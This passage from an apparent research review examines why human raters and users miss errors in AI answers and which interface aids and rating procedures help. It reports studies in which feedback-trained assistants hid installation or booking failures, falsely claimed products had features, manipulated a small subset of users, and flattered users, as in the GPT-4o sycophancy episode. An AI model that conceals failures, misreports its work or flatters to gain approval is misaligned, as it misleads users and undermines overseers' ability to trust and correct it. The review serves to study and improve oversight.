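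P(A preferred to B) = σ(G_obs(A) − G_obs(B))

Standard RLHF treats the same choices as evidence about G. It would therefore train the model to maximise G_obs, even with unlimited data from perfectly consistent raters.

One of the paper's examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The following numbers are invented. Installation fails half the time. A successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, and doing nothing 0. A hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. The log is blank both after a hidden failure and when the assistant does nothing, and the rater believes that 10% of blank logs come from hidden failures.

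| Behaviour | Real value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −0.6 |
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 |

Showing errors is best for the user, but RLHF would teach the assistant to hide them. In this example, hiding errors gets the assistant a higher rating unless the rater suspects that more than five in six blank logs conceal a failure.

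Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF favours a behaviour that looks better than the truly best one but is worth less, at least one of two things has happened. One is that raters overestimate its value by more than they would for the best behaviour, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. The other is that they underestimate its value by less, because the model has given up something of real value to look good, which the paper calls overjustification. The proof assumes that what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened.

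Overjustification may also lead to long answers, separately from the amplification of a slight preference for length. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves a blank log, and a suspicious rater takes a blank log to mean that the assistant did nothing. The assistant can then get a higher rating by printing a long record of its work, even though the rater would rather not read it. Making raters more suspicious could therefore lead the assistant to pad its output instead of hiding failures.

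Adjusting RLHF to account for what raters can and can't see helps in some cases. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF led to the wrong behaviour, an adjusted version led to the right one in three. But the adjustment requires knowing what raters believe about the part they can't see, and sometimes the true goal remains ambiguous even when those beliefs are known perfectly.

The theory explains why RLHF can reward misleading work, but not how often it does so in practice. It deals with information raters never receive, which isn't quite the same as a passage they have no time to read. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to raters with limited time and attention.

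### Satisfied customers, disappointed later

An experiment with 200 people shows that an immediate rating can reveal little. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a shopping assistant based on Llama-3-8B. One was trained on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation, and the other on ratings they gave after learning how their purchase turned out. Participants then shopped for products with particular features, but only the assistant could see which products had them.

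| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

Customers were about equally satisfied with both assistants until they learned what they had bought. They couldn't inspect the hidden features, so the problem was missing information more than poor attention. The human study also didn't include the model from before this training, so it can't show how much worse training on immediate ratings made the model.

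*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a related study by some of the same researchers, does compare the assistant before and after training, though without human readers. A language model classified what the assistant claimed about a feature the customer wanted. When the product lacked the feature, the assistant said it was present 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it said the feature was present 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. If half the products have the feature and the assistant knows which, a customer who is told that a product has it can be 88% sure before training but only 59% sure afterwards. Even a careful reader would therefore struggle to spot the false claims without another source.

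All these results come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are far less capable than current models. A stronger model can more often get approval by answering correctly, but its wrong answers may also be more persuasive.

### Learning from users instead of paid raters

Companies increasingly want to train on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because these are free and plentiful. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, and users tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant claimed that bookings had succeeded or tried to talk users out of booking. This closely resembles the hidden error messages in the theory. In another setting,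 the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only with the users who rewarded it, even when they were only 2% of users. Someone checking average ratings or a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem.

Carroll is also one of the critics of the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and say this has happened in production with user feedback. But they object that the experiment doesn't show how strong those incentives are when companies use paid raters.

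In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

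Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because users had reacted well. The problem became clear within two days of the full release. A fault that raises individual ratings can therefore still be obvious to people who look at many conversations or know what to look for.

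The withdrawal is good evidence that approval can mislead a company about a model, but it doesn't show that users missed more factual errors. OpenAI didn't measure whether users caught errors, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. Much of the problem was also what the model endorsed, not just its tone.

Users and paid raters make different mistakes. A user judges a reply to their own question, often about their own plans or beliefs, and has a personal reason to enjoy agreement. A paid rater usually has no such stake, and a company can give them instructions, extra time and a bonus for finding errors. A user may later discover that a booking failed or a program crashed, which a paid rater rarely does, but a thumbs-up given straight after the reply doesn't reflect those discoveries.

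Paid comparisons also have weaknesses. When the researcher secretly swapped people's preferences in an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that people may hold only weak preferences between two unfamiliar texts, but it doesn't show whether they would miss a factual error in either one.

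## Which interface changes help readers catch errors?

Designers can also add aids to a model's finished answer, such as marks on doubtful figures or passages from a source. Accurate marks have helped readers catch errors, and source passages have saved them time without making them miss more errors. An explanation from a second AI saved even more time, but readers accepted most of the wrong answers. Several other aids mainly made people follow less of a model's advice, right or wrong.

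### Marking doubtful figures

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked people which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool. The AI tool cut the average time per comparison from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. But when the tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one of the cars, only 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search engine users. The two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

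The second experiment tested a remedy with 120 people who used an AI tool built on the old model GPT-3. One group saw numbers in red if the model had assigned those numbers a probability of 50% or less. Another group also saw the remaining numbers in green, and a third saw plain text. Participants made two easy comparisons and then a hard one, for which the tool's first reply was likely to be wrong.

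| Version | Chose the right car in the hard comparison | Average queries in that comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% | 2.2 |
| Red marks | 53% | 3.0 |
| Red and green marks | 58% | 3.6 |

Accuracy on the easy comparisons was high in all three groups, so the marks did not noticeably discourage people from accepting correct answers. People with marks took longer on the hard comparison, mainly because they asked again. Even so, the 31 people with marks who began by asking the tool to compare the two cars directly made only 15 useful follow-up queries in total.

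The design favoured the marks because the researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the hard comparison. Wrong numbers were therefore usually red, correct ones usually were not, and asking again produced the right answer. In ordinary use, a model can give a wrong number with high confidence or repeat it when asked again. The improved scores were also close to the 50% expected by chance. People with plain text scored below chance because the tool's error pointed them to the wrong car.

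A field experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested marking up AI drafts for a longer writing task. Business researchers had 70 hours to write two company summaries and could use as much of a ChatGPT draft as they liked, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports 140 participants. One group saw possibly false statements in orange and, below the draft, a list in blue of requested items that ChatGPT had left out. A second group also saw purple marks on text that matched the request or known sources. The third group saw no marks.

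People without marks missed 31% more errors in one summary and 10% more in the other. They caught 17% of the omissions, compared with 54% for people with orange and blue marks and 48% for people with orange, blue and purple marks. People overlooked about half of the missing items even when these were listed under the draft. Using all three colors took 43% longer than using no marks for the first summary and 61% longer for the second. Using only orange and blue took no significant extra time.

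Both experiments suggest that marking text as probably correct slows readers and adds little benefit. Neither shows how well software would mark text on its own, because people did part of the marking in the Accenture experiment. MIT Sloan Management Review doesn't report whether the orange marks led anyone to delete true statements.

Participants who saw the marks were no more likely than the others to say they knew which errors to look for. Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* reports that the MIT researcher Gosline sees this as a sign of overconfidence. Another explanation is that people followed the marks without learning anything about errors in general.

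### When marks miss the error

Highlighting words helped readers much less in an experiment where the highlights probably matched the errors less well. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and asked them to estimate how many beans were in two jars. People answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. About half of the LSAT advice was wrong. For one group, words to which the model had given a low probability appeared in red or pink.

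When people's first answer to an LSAT question differed from the advice, they switched to wrong advice 38% of the time with highlighting and 56% without it. They also switched to right advice less often with highlighting, 52% of the time instead of 66%. This is close to what we would expect if highlighting had only made them less willing to follow advice.

A word can have a low probability because the model could have said the same thing another way, so marks based on probability may land on harmless words. Other signals may work better. Spatharioti and colleagues cite a study of AI-written code in which marking the parts a programmer was likely to edit worked better than marking text based on the model's probabilities.

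Highlighting can also increase misplaced confidence. In the LSAT task, people who saw highlights gained more confidence after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. Wrong decisions included rejecting good advice, so this doesn't show that highlights made wrong answers more believable. The HoT experiment comes closer to showing that, since students accepted more wrong answers when key facts were highlighted, though those highlights didn't signal uncertainty.

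Readers may also assume that unmarked text is correct. The MIT and Accenture team left some planted errors unmarked, which could have tested this, but the published article doesn't report results for those errors separately. It is therefore still unclear whether marks draw attention away from other errors. This matters for any tool that misses some errors.

### Source passages or a second AI's opinion

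A reader can also check an answer against its source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% were wrong, and the researchers had matched the wrong answers to the right ones in format and level of detail.

One group could open and search the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer. The third saw an explanation from a second AI and had no access to the article.

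| Support | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 2.0 | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 1.9 | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.8 | 25 seconds |

The times cover correct judgements only. We calculated the acceptance rates from the paper's overall figures, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong:

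share of wrong answers accepted = (0.3 + overall acceptance − overall accuracy) / 0.6

The AI explanation more than doubled the false acceptance rate, but d′ hardly changed because readers also accepted nearly all the right answers. The effect was therefore mostly a bias toward accepting answers. This problem was not visible in overall accuracy, which did not differ significantly between the full article (85.7%) and the explanation (80.8%).

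At these rates, if errors were rare, readers would make fewer mistakes in total with the explanation than with the full article. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, readers with the explanation would miss about 30 errors and reject 18 right answers, while readers with the full article would miss 13 and reject 87. The full article would still be the better choice if a missed error did more harm than about four needless rejections, as it easily could in medical or legal records.

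In this experiment, Irons and colleagues told readers that the second AI would check the answer, but prompted it to justify the answer. Readers therefore mostly got a defence that they believed was a check, although the AI sometimes argued against wrong answers anyway. An AI instructed to look for faults, like the critics that companies have built for paid raters, might help more. Another option is to show readers arguments for and against the answer, but in earlier experiments this mainly made them stricter.

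The three paragraphs cut the time by more than a quarter, and readers accepted slightly fewer answers, both right and wrong. Some may have rejected right answers because the paragraphs didn't contain enough evidence. This seems most likely when an answer draws on several parts of an article.

These results also come from people who used the support, because the researchers excluded articles for which a participant had barely opened it. Everyday readers often leave such support unopened, as most people did with citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues.

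### Reasoning in separate steps

An interface can split a long chain of reasoning into parts that readers inspect one at a time. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested this with 125 people on math problems.

| Display | Errors detected |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step text | 73.5% |
| Interactive steps | 80.6% |
| Interactive program | 82.5% |
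| Interactive graph | 85.6% |

These gains are promising, but a detection rate alone doesn't show that readers are better at telling errors from correct statements, because readers who flag more of everything will also catch more real errors. Layouts may also differ in how many false alarms they cause, as the study by Lim and colleagues suggested.

A similar idea had less success in Schröppel (2026), *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A model wrote its reasoning in steps, each containing everything needed to check it. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier ones it depended on, and correct the model at the step where it had gone wrong. The study analysed 80 of the 122 people it recruited, excluding those who failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text. Each person judged four solutions to school mathematics problems, two of them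 wrong.

| Measure | New format | Standard text |
|---|---|---|
| Rated usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Rated ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognised at least one error | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
| Wrong solutions fixed, among those people | 36% | 60% |

People found the new format significantly more useful and easier to use than standard text, but they were no better at judging solutions or fixing errors with it. They did better on both tasks with standard text, though not significantly.

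The paper doesn't report false acceptance rates, but they can be bounded from its figures. With the new format, 24 of 37 people recognised neither error, so the group accepted at least 65% of the wrong solutions. With standard text, accuracy was 68%, so the percentage of right solutions accepted and the percentage of wrong solutions rejected add up to 136%. The first percentage can't exceed 100%, so this group rejected at least 36% of the wrong solutions and accepted at most 64%. The new format therefore had the higher false acceptance rate in this sample, by between about 1 and 32 percentage points.

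With so few people, that difference could be due to chance. The model also wrote separate solutions for each format, so one set may have contained more obvious errors. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits, since the new format made the model's output about three times as long. Each step had to repeat information so that readers could check it on its own.

An interface can also highlight suspected errors. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system for reasoning that can exceed 100 steps. It searches the web for evidence on factual claims and uses a logic solver to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. It then draws the steps as a diagram, with suspected errors and everything that depends on them in red. One user traced a wrong answer in a 97-step subtraction to a step where the model had borrowed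 from the thousands column without reducing that digit.

In tests, ReasonDiag flagged about 80% of the faulty steps, but only 31% of its flags were correct. If these averages held for 100 steps with 10 errors, the system would flag about 26 steps, 8 of them faulty. A reader who checked only the flagged steps could find at most 8 of the 10 errors. That would help someone who would otherwise check very little, but not someone who would otherwise read every step.

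Sixteen users rated ReasonDiag 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps, although some found the diagrams unreadable when many lines crossed. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many errors the users caught or compare these users with people reading plain text. Schröppel's experiment shows why ratings can't replace that comparison.

### Warnings and second answers

A general warning is the easiest aid to add, and it worked better than we might expect. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people 18 answers each from GPT-3.5. A third of the answers were right, a third contained a subtle error and a third an obvious one. About half of the participants also saw a warning with every answer that responses might be inaccurate, based on ChatGPT's notice at the time.

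| Type of answer | Rated accuracy without warning (1–5) | Rated accuracy with warning | Errors detected without warning | Errors detected with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Subtle error | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Obvious error | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered readers' belief in wrong answers but not in right ones, so they became slightly better at telling the two apart. This is surprising, because the same warning appeared with every answer and contained no clue about which ones were wrong. It may have prompted people to use knowledge they already had. Many of the errors, such as the claim that the sun looks pale violet from space, were strange enough for this to work.

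Two-thirds of the answers were wrong, so the warning was also much more appropriate than it would be for a chatbot that rarely errs. People who see the same warning every day may stop noticing it. They may also gain little more from it, since the tested warning imitates one that ChatGPT was already showing its users.

Bo and colleagues tested a similar disclaimer, highlighting, and a version of the advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The table covers the LSAT questions and again excludes people whose first answer matched the advice.

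| Aid | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

The disclaimer looks best and took hardly any extra time. But the ranking is uncertain, because each d′, which we calculated from the paper's rates, has a standard error of roughly 0.2. In the bean-jar task, the disclaimer did not significantly improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

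Bo and colleagues conclude that these aids reduce overreliance but generally don't improve appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They measured this by dividing how often people followed right advice by how often they followed wrong advice. The disclaimer raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 on the LSAT questions (p = 0.04). That was the only significant improvement in twelve comparisons across the two tasks, so it could easily be chance.

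The ratio can also change when only the readers' threshold moves. In the invented example of polish A, it falls from 1.75 to 1.54 while d′ stays almost the same. The disclaimer result is more encouraging than a rise in the ratio alone, because people followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice.

Showing a second answer from the same model gives readers a more specific warning, because disagreement suggests that at least one answer is wrong. In *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024), 252 people read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. When the passages disagreed, people thought the AI was less capable and understood the text better. These effects were stronger with two passages than with three.

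The experiment used a single question and tested comprehension, so it doesn't show that people worked out which passage was wrong. Reading two passages also takes longer than reading one, and if the model makes the same mistake in both, comparing them won't reveal it.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another approach makes people think before they can rely on the AI, for example by asking them to commit to their own answer first. In 2021, before chatbots were widespread, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To trust or to think* that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance.

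In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone answered LSAT questions before seeing the model's advice, but this did not prevent overreliance. When wrong advice differed from their own answer, people without a further aid switched to it 56% of the time. Many had little reason to defend their first answers, since only 36% of those answers were right. Accuracy rose to 46% after the advice, but it would have reached 62% if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had given it.

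Every participant answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helped. A direct test would need a group that saw the advice immediately. The researchers had everyone answer first partly because they expected people who see a question and its advice together to engage less and rely on the advice more.

They did test another way of making people think. For the bean jars, the model described its calculation but left out the last step, so people had to work out the estimate themselves. In the results below, any move towards the model's estimate counts as following the advice.

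| Advice on bean jars | Followed when it would help | Followed when it would not help | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| With final estimate | 91% | 85% | 0.30 |
| Without final estimate | 67% | 57% | 0.26 |

People followed much less advice of both kinds and were no better at telling the two kinds apart. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. Some probably decided that the last calculation wasn't worth the effort. Extra work helps people catch errors only if it gives them information about whether the answer is right, and multiplying two numbers from the model's own estimate doesn't do that.

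### Do these aids work on polished answers?

None of these experiments showed readers the same wrong answer in both plain and polished form, each with and without an aid, so we don't know whether any of the aids counteracts the effects of layout or tone. The experiments with hedges and confidence-matched wording changed the tone itself rather than testing whether an aid could counteract it.

Irons and colleagues add a little evidence on longer answers, comparing lists and summaries with short answers such as the place where a study was done. On short answers, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. On lists and summaries, readers with the AI explanation accepted more answers and judged them less accurately than readers with the full article. Accuracy was also lower with the three paragraphs, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons. The analysis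 was exploratory, and the lists and summaries were harder to check as well as longer.

The results suggest that support that works for a single fact may fail for a summary, where the evidence is spread over many paragraphs. The Accenture drafts and the reasoning in ReasonDiag were also long, but neither study compared them with shorter versions.

An aid could also help readers catch more errors without reducing the effect of polish. Suppose readers accept 40% of plain wrong answers and 55% of polished ones, and a warning lowers both figures by 10 points. Readers would still accept 15 more wrong answers per 100 when the answers are polished. Marking the faulty claim might narrow that gap, because the mark directs readers to the same claim however the answer is presented. In a heavily formatted answer, though, the mark might be harder to notice among the bold text, headings and colours.

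## Which rating procedures resist presentation effects?

Besides the interface, companies that pay raters can change the questions they ask, the text raters see, and how much time and help raters get. The best-measured improvements come from pooling several people's judgements, showing raters quotations from sources, and using an AI rater for cases where its confidence is high. Removing style differences before rating is a more direct remedy, but researchers have hardly tested whether it helps people catch errors.

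### One vote or separate marks

An overall vote mixes correctness with everything else a rater likes about an answer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared overall preferences for clinical answers with the answers' separate marks on safety-critical criteria. The preferred answers tended to be longer and to get worse safety marks, a conflict that votes alone would not have revealed.

Asking separate questions can also make ratings more consistent. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), annotators first chose the text with the better content and then the one with the better style. Their agreement was 0.779 on content and 0.641 on style. However, agreement doesn't show that ratings are accurate, because raters who all trust the same confident tone will also agree with each other.

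Raters who mark different kinds of errors separately are still subject to the halo effect. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, for example, raters marked off-topic answers as factually wrong. Checking facts takes research, so a hurried rater may base that mark on a general impression of the answer. Having different people judge quality and errors did not solve the problem, because those marking errors could still see how assertive each answer was. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, several examples and trained raters could partially remedy this.

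### Marking single claims

A rater who must judge every claim can't let a false one pass because the rest of the answer looks good. Presenting the claims as a plain list also removes headings and bold text. But raters working from such a list can miss other faults, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the claims, even if they are all true, or the omission of something important.

Claim-level marks are also less reliable than they look. In *EJAI* (2026), a study of an AI tool that answers questions about data centres, two researchers independently judged whether the evidence supported each of 185 claims. They agreed on 88.6% of the claims, mostly because both judged most claims to be supported. Of their 370 judgements, 35 were "unsupported". These figures imply that both researchers flagged the same claim only 7 times, and that only one of them flagged another 21 claims. In each of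 those 21 cases, one researcher missed an error or the other raised a false alarm.

### Rewriting both answers in one style

Another option is to have a language model rewrite both answers in the same neutral style before the rater sees them. Here is an invented pair of answers to the earlier question about a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20%.

| Step | Answer A (right) | Answer B (wrong) |
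|---|---|---|
| Original | "I think it ends 4% lower, since the fall is on a bigger number." | A bold heading, "Net change: 0%", a list of the two changes and a formal closing sentence |
| Claims | The price ends 4% lower. The fall applies to the raised price. | The price ends unchanged. The two changes offset each other. |
| Rewritten | "The price ends 4% lower. The 20% fall applies to the raised price." | "The price ends where it started. The 20% rise and the 20% fall offset each other." |

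After the rewrite, the rater compares two short texts in the same tone. But the rewrite has removed "I think", which would be a useful clue if the model hedged mainly when it was wrong. If the user had asked for a table, the rewrite would have removed that too, so someone would have to judge the layout separately on the original.

A more serious risk is that the rewriting model corrects answer B by writing that the price ends 4% lower. The rater then sees two right answers, and the company may record a preference for an original that was wrong. The model could also make answer A wrong, for example by changing "4% lower" to "4% higher". Companies can measure both problems by rewriting answers with known errors and checking what changed.

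In at least one narrow case, a model can rewrite solutions and almost always keep their final answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained a model to rewrite solutions to school mathematics problems, and it kept the final answer 99.8% of the time. However, they trained it specifically to keep the answer, and the figure doesn't cover changes to earlier steps.

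Rewriting both answers in the same style might not produce many more correct labels, even if the rewriting were perfect. Under the bell-curve assumptions introduced at the start, a rater picks the right answer 71% of the time when the styles match, and an average of 70.5% of the time when only one answer has polish A and that answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. Matching the styles therefore gains only half a percentage point. A rewriter that corrected the wrong answer in 3 of every 100 pairs would cancel that gain, because the rater could only guess between two right answers. The main benefit would be that raters' mistakes no longer favoured polish, so training would not amplify that preference.

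No published experiment seems to count the errors people catch in the same answers before and after a neutral rewrite. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019), one of the closest, masked words that carried style, but it asked raters to judge how similar two texts were in content rather than to find errors. Masking words also can't remove differences in layout or length.

### Matching length

Researchers can also check whether raters still prefer a text when it is no longer than the alternative. *SAGA* (2026) did this for a method of training Nordic language models. Excluding ties, native speakers chose the method's Icelandic text in 78% of judgements, and in 77% when it was no longer than the other text. For Danish, the figures were 70% and 76%. Length therefore probably doesn't explain the preference, but the check covered only 19 Icelandic and 14 Danish pairs, and the raters judged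 quality, not errors.

Forcing answers to a given length can change their content. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was longer in 99.3% of the original pairs. People chose it only 66.9% of the time, so they were not just picking the longer text. To reverse the lengths, the researchers had a model write new outputs to a set word count, and 12 annotators who had judged the originals made 300 further judgements. The researchers acknowledge that this test cannot separate length bias from real differences in quality. A model that has to give an excellent answer in fewer words may need to leave something out.

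### Experience, time and pay

Experienced raters with plenty of time still miss errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors from OpenAI's rating pool review programs containing planted bugs. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. AI critics still caught substantially more of the bugs. The researchers thought this was mainly because the contractors' reviews were brief, and then because the contractors had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

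Practice seems to make raters more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, people recruited online fact-checked single sentences written by Gemini. Individual accuracy was 75.1% in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, when the pool had more practice, though some of this gain could have come from weaker raters dropping out. Taking the majority verdict of about five or six people raised first-round accuracy to 80.6%. A majority vote can correct individual slips, but not a mistake that most raters share, such as trusting a confident tone.

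Offering a bonus made no difference in one experiment, but the experiment was a poor test of paying people to find errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told some of their 192 participants that they could earn a £6 bonus for how they questioned an AI model. To earn it, a participant had to question the model in a way that made it ten percentage points more accurate on similar questions when it imitated their approach, and nobody did so. A bonus for each error found would be much easier to understand and to earn.

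Web access doesn't guarantee better checking either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Readers in the experiment by Irons and colleagues had an easier task because they knew which article the answer came from.

### Planted errors and rare errors

Ordinary attention checks can't show whether raters catch errors. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, raters scored off-topic answers below the alternative more than 97% of the time. But in the second experiment, raters from the same recruitment site missed about four in five factual errors in ordinary answers. Noticing that an answer is about the wrong subject takes much less work than checking its facts.

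A company can measure how often raters miss errors by planting known errors among the answers. If a rater misses 6 of 20, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with a standard error of about 10 points. Around 100 planted errors would bring the standard error below 5 points. The company can then use the miss rate to correct its estimate of how often the model errs. If raters flag 6% of the model's own answers and miss 40% of planted errors, the true error rate is about 10%, assuming the flags are correct and the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones.

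That last assumption may fail. The planted bugs in the study by McAleese and colleagues were harder to find than the natural bugs, but the natural bugs included only those a person had already caught. Planting the same errors in both plain and polished answers would also measure the effect of presentation.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should itself help, because a rater who wants to be right as often as possible should accept doubtful answers more readily when nearly all answers are right. The table shows the best threshold for a rater with a d′ of 2, which is about the d′ of readers who had the full article in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

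| Share of answers that are wrong | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 20% | 95% | 38% |
| 5% | 99% | 68% |

The rater misses errors four times as often in the last row as in the first, despite being equally able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Paying the same amount for every correct verdict encourages this. If rejecting a wrong answer paid 19 times as much as accepting a right one, the best threshold at a 5% error rate would be the same as at 50% with equal pay. Alternatively, adding 200 wrong answers to a set of 1,000 that already includes 50 would raise the share of wrong answers from 5% to 21%, but raters would have a fifth more answers to check.

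Real raters may also check less carefully when they rarely find errors, which would reduce discrimination as well. No experiment seems to vary how often an AI model is wrong and measure the effect on raters' misses. The nearest evidence is from Recchia and colleagues, who told participants that the model was usually right. It was right on three of the four questions each person saw, which covered law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. After talking to the model, participants raised the probability they assigned to its original answer from 53% to 81%. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's.

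### AI critics

An AI critic reads an answer and points out possible faults for the rater. OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early example from 2024, reviewed code. Contractors planted bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of each program. They could judge the critiques more easily because they knew where the bug was. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the critic.

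The critic also reported more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people did, and longer critiques listed more problems, both real and invented. When contractors started from the critic's comments, they wrote more complete reviews than they did alone and included fewer invented problems than the critic did alone. They often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own, so a bug the critic missed could easily go unnoticed.

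OpenAI also ran the critic on training answers that one rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second rater reviewing it marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so for 6% of the "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates how much the critic helped raters, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Some raters may also have believed a false criticism. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether the new ratings would train a better model.

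Raters may come to depend on a critic. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only one paper and four people, the closer agreement could be chance, but a shared critique could plausibly make raters agree without making them more accurate.

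Screening work with an AI critic can also keep errors from reaching human reviewers. For *Counsel* (2026), annotators checked AI judges' reports of errors in the work of AI agents. To save effort, they reviewed only complete records in which a judge had flagged at least one error, so they never saw errors in records that no judge had flagged. The share of work flagged depends heavily on the judge. On the 185 claims in *EJAI*, GPT-4o flagged 3.8% as unsupported and GPT-6 Astra flagged 13.5%.

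### Dividing the work between people and AI

Jain and colleagues used an AI rater that searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. They measured its confidence as the share of valid verdicts that matched the most common one. When confidence was above 62%, they kept the AI's verdict. Otherwise, they used the majority verdict of human raters.

| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
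| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with search results and quotations for the people | 91.3% |

People judged only 280 sentences under this system. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and unassisted people 71.3%. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers picked a threshold that worked well on the same sentences.

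The system can't correct the AI's confident mistakes. The reported accuracies imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 111 of them among the doubtful sentences. The other 125, more than half, never reached a person. A company could send raters a random sample of the confident verdicts to find out what kinds of errors they contain.

The type of AI help also affected raters' accuracy. Showing raters search results and selected quotations raised their individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. In the later round, with more practised raters, quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence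 lowered overall accuracy. Companies may therefore need to retest any form of help as their raters improve.

### Debate

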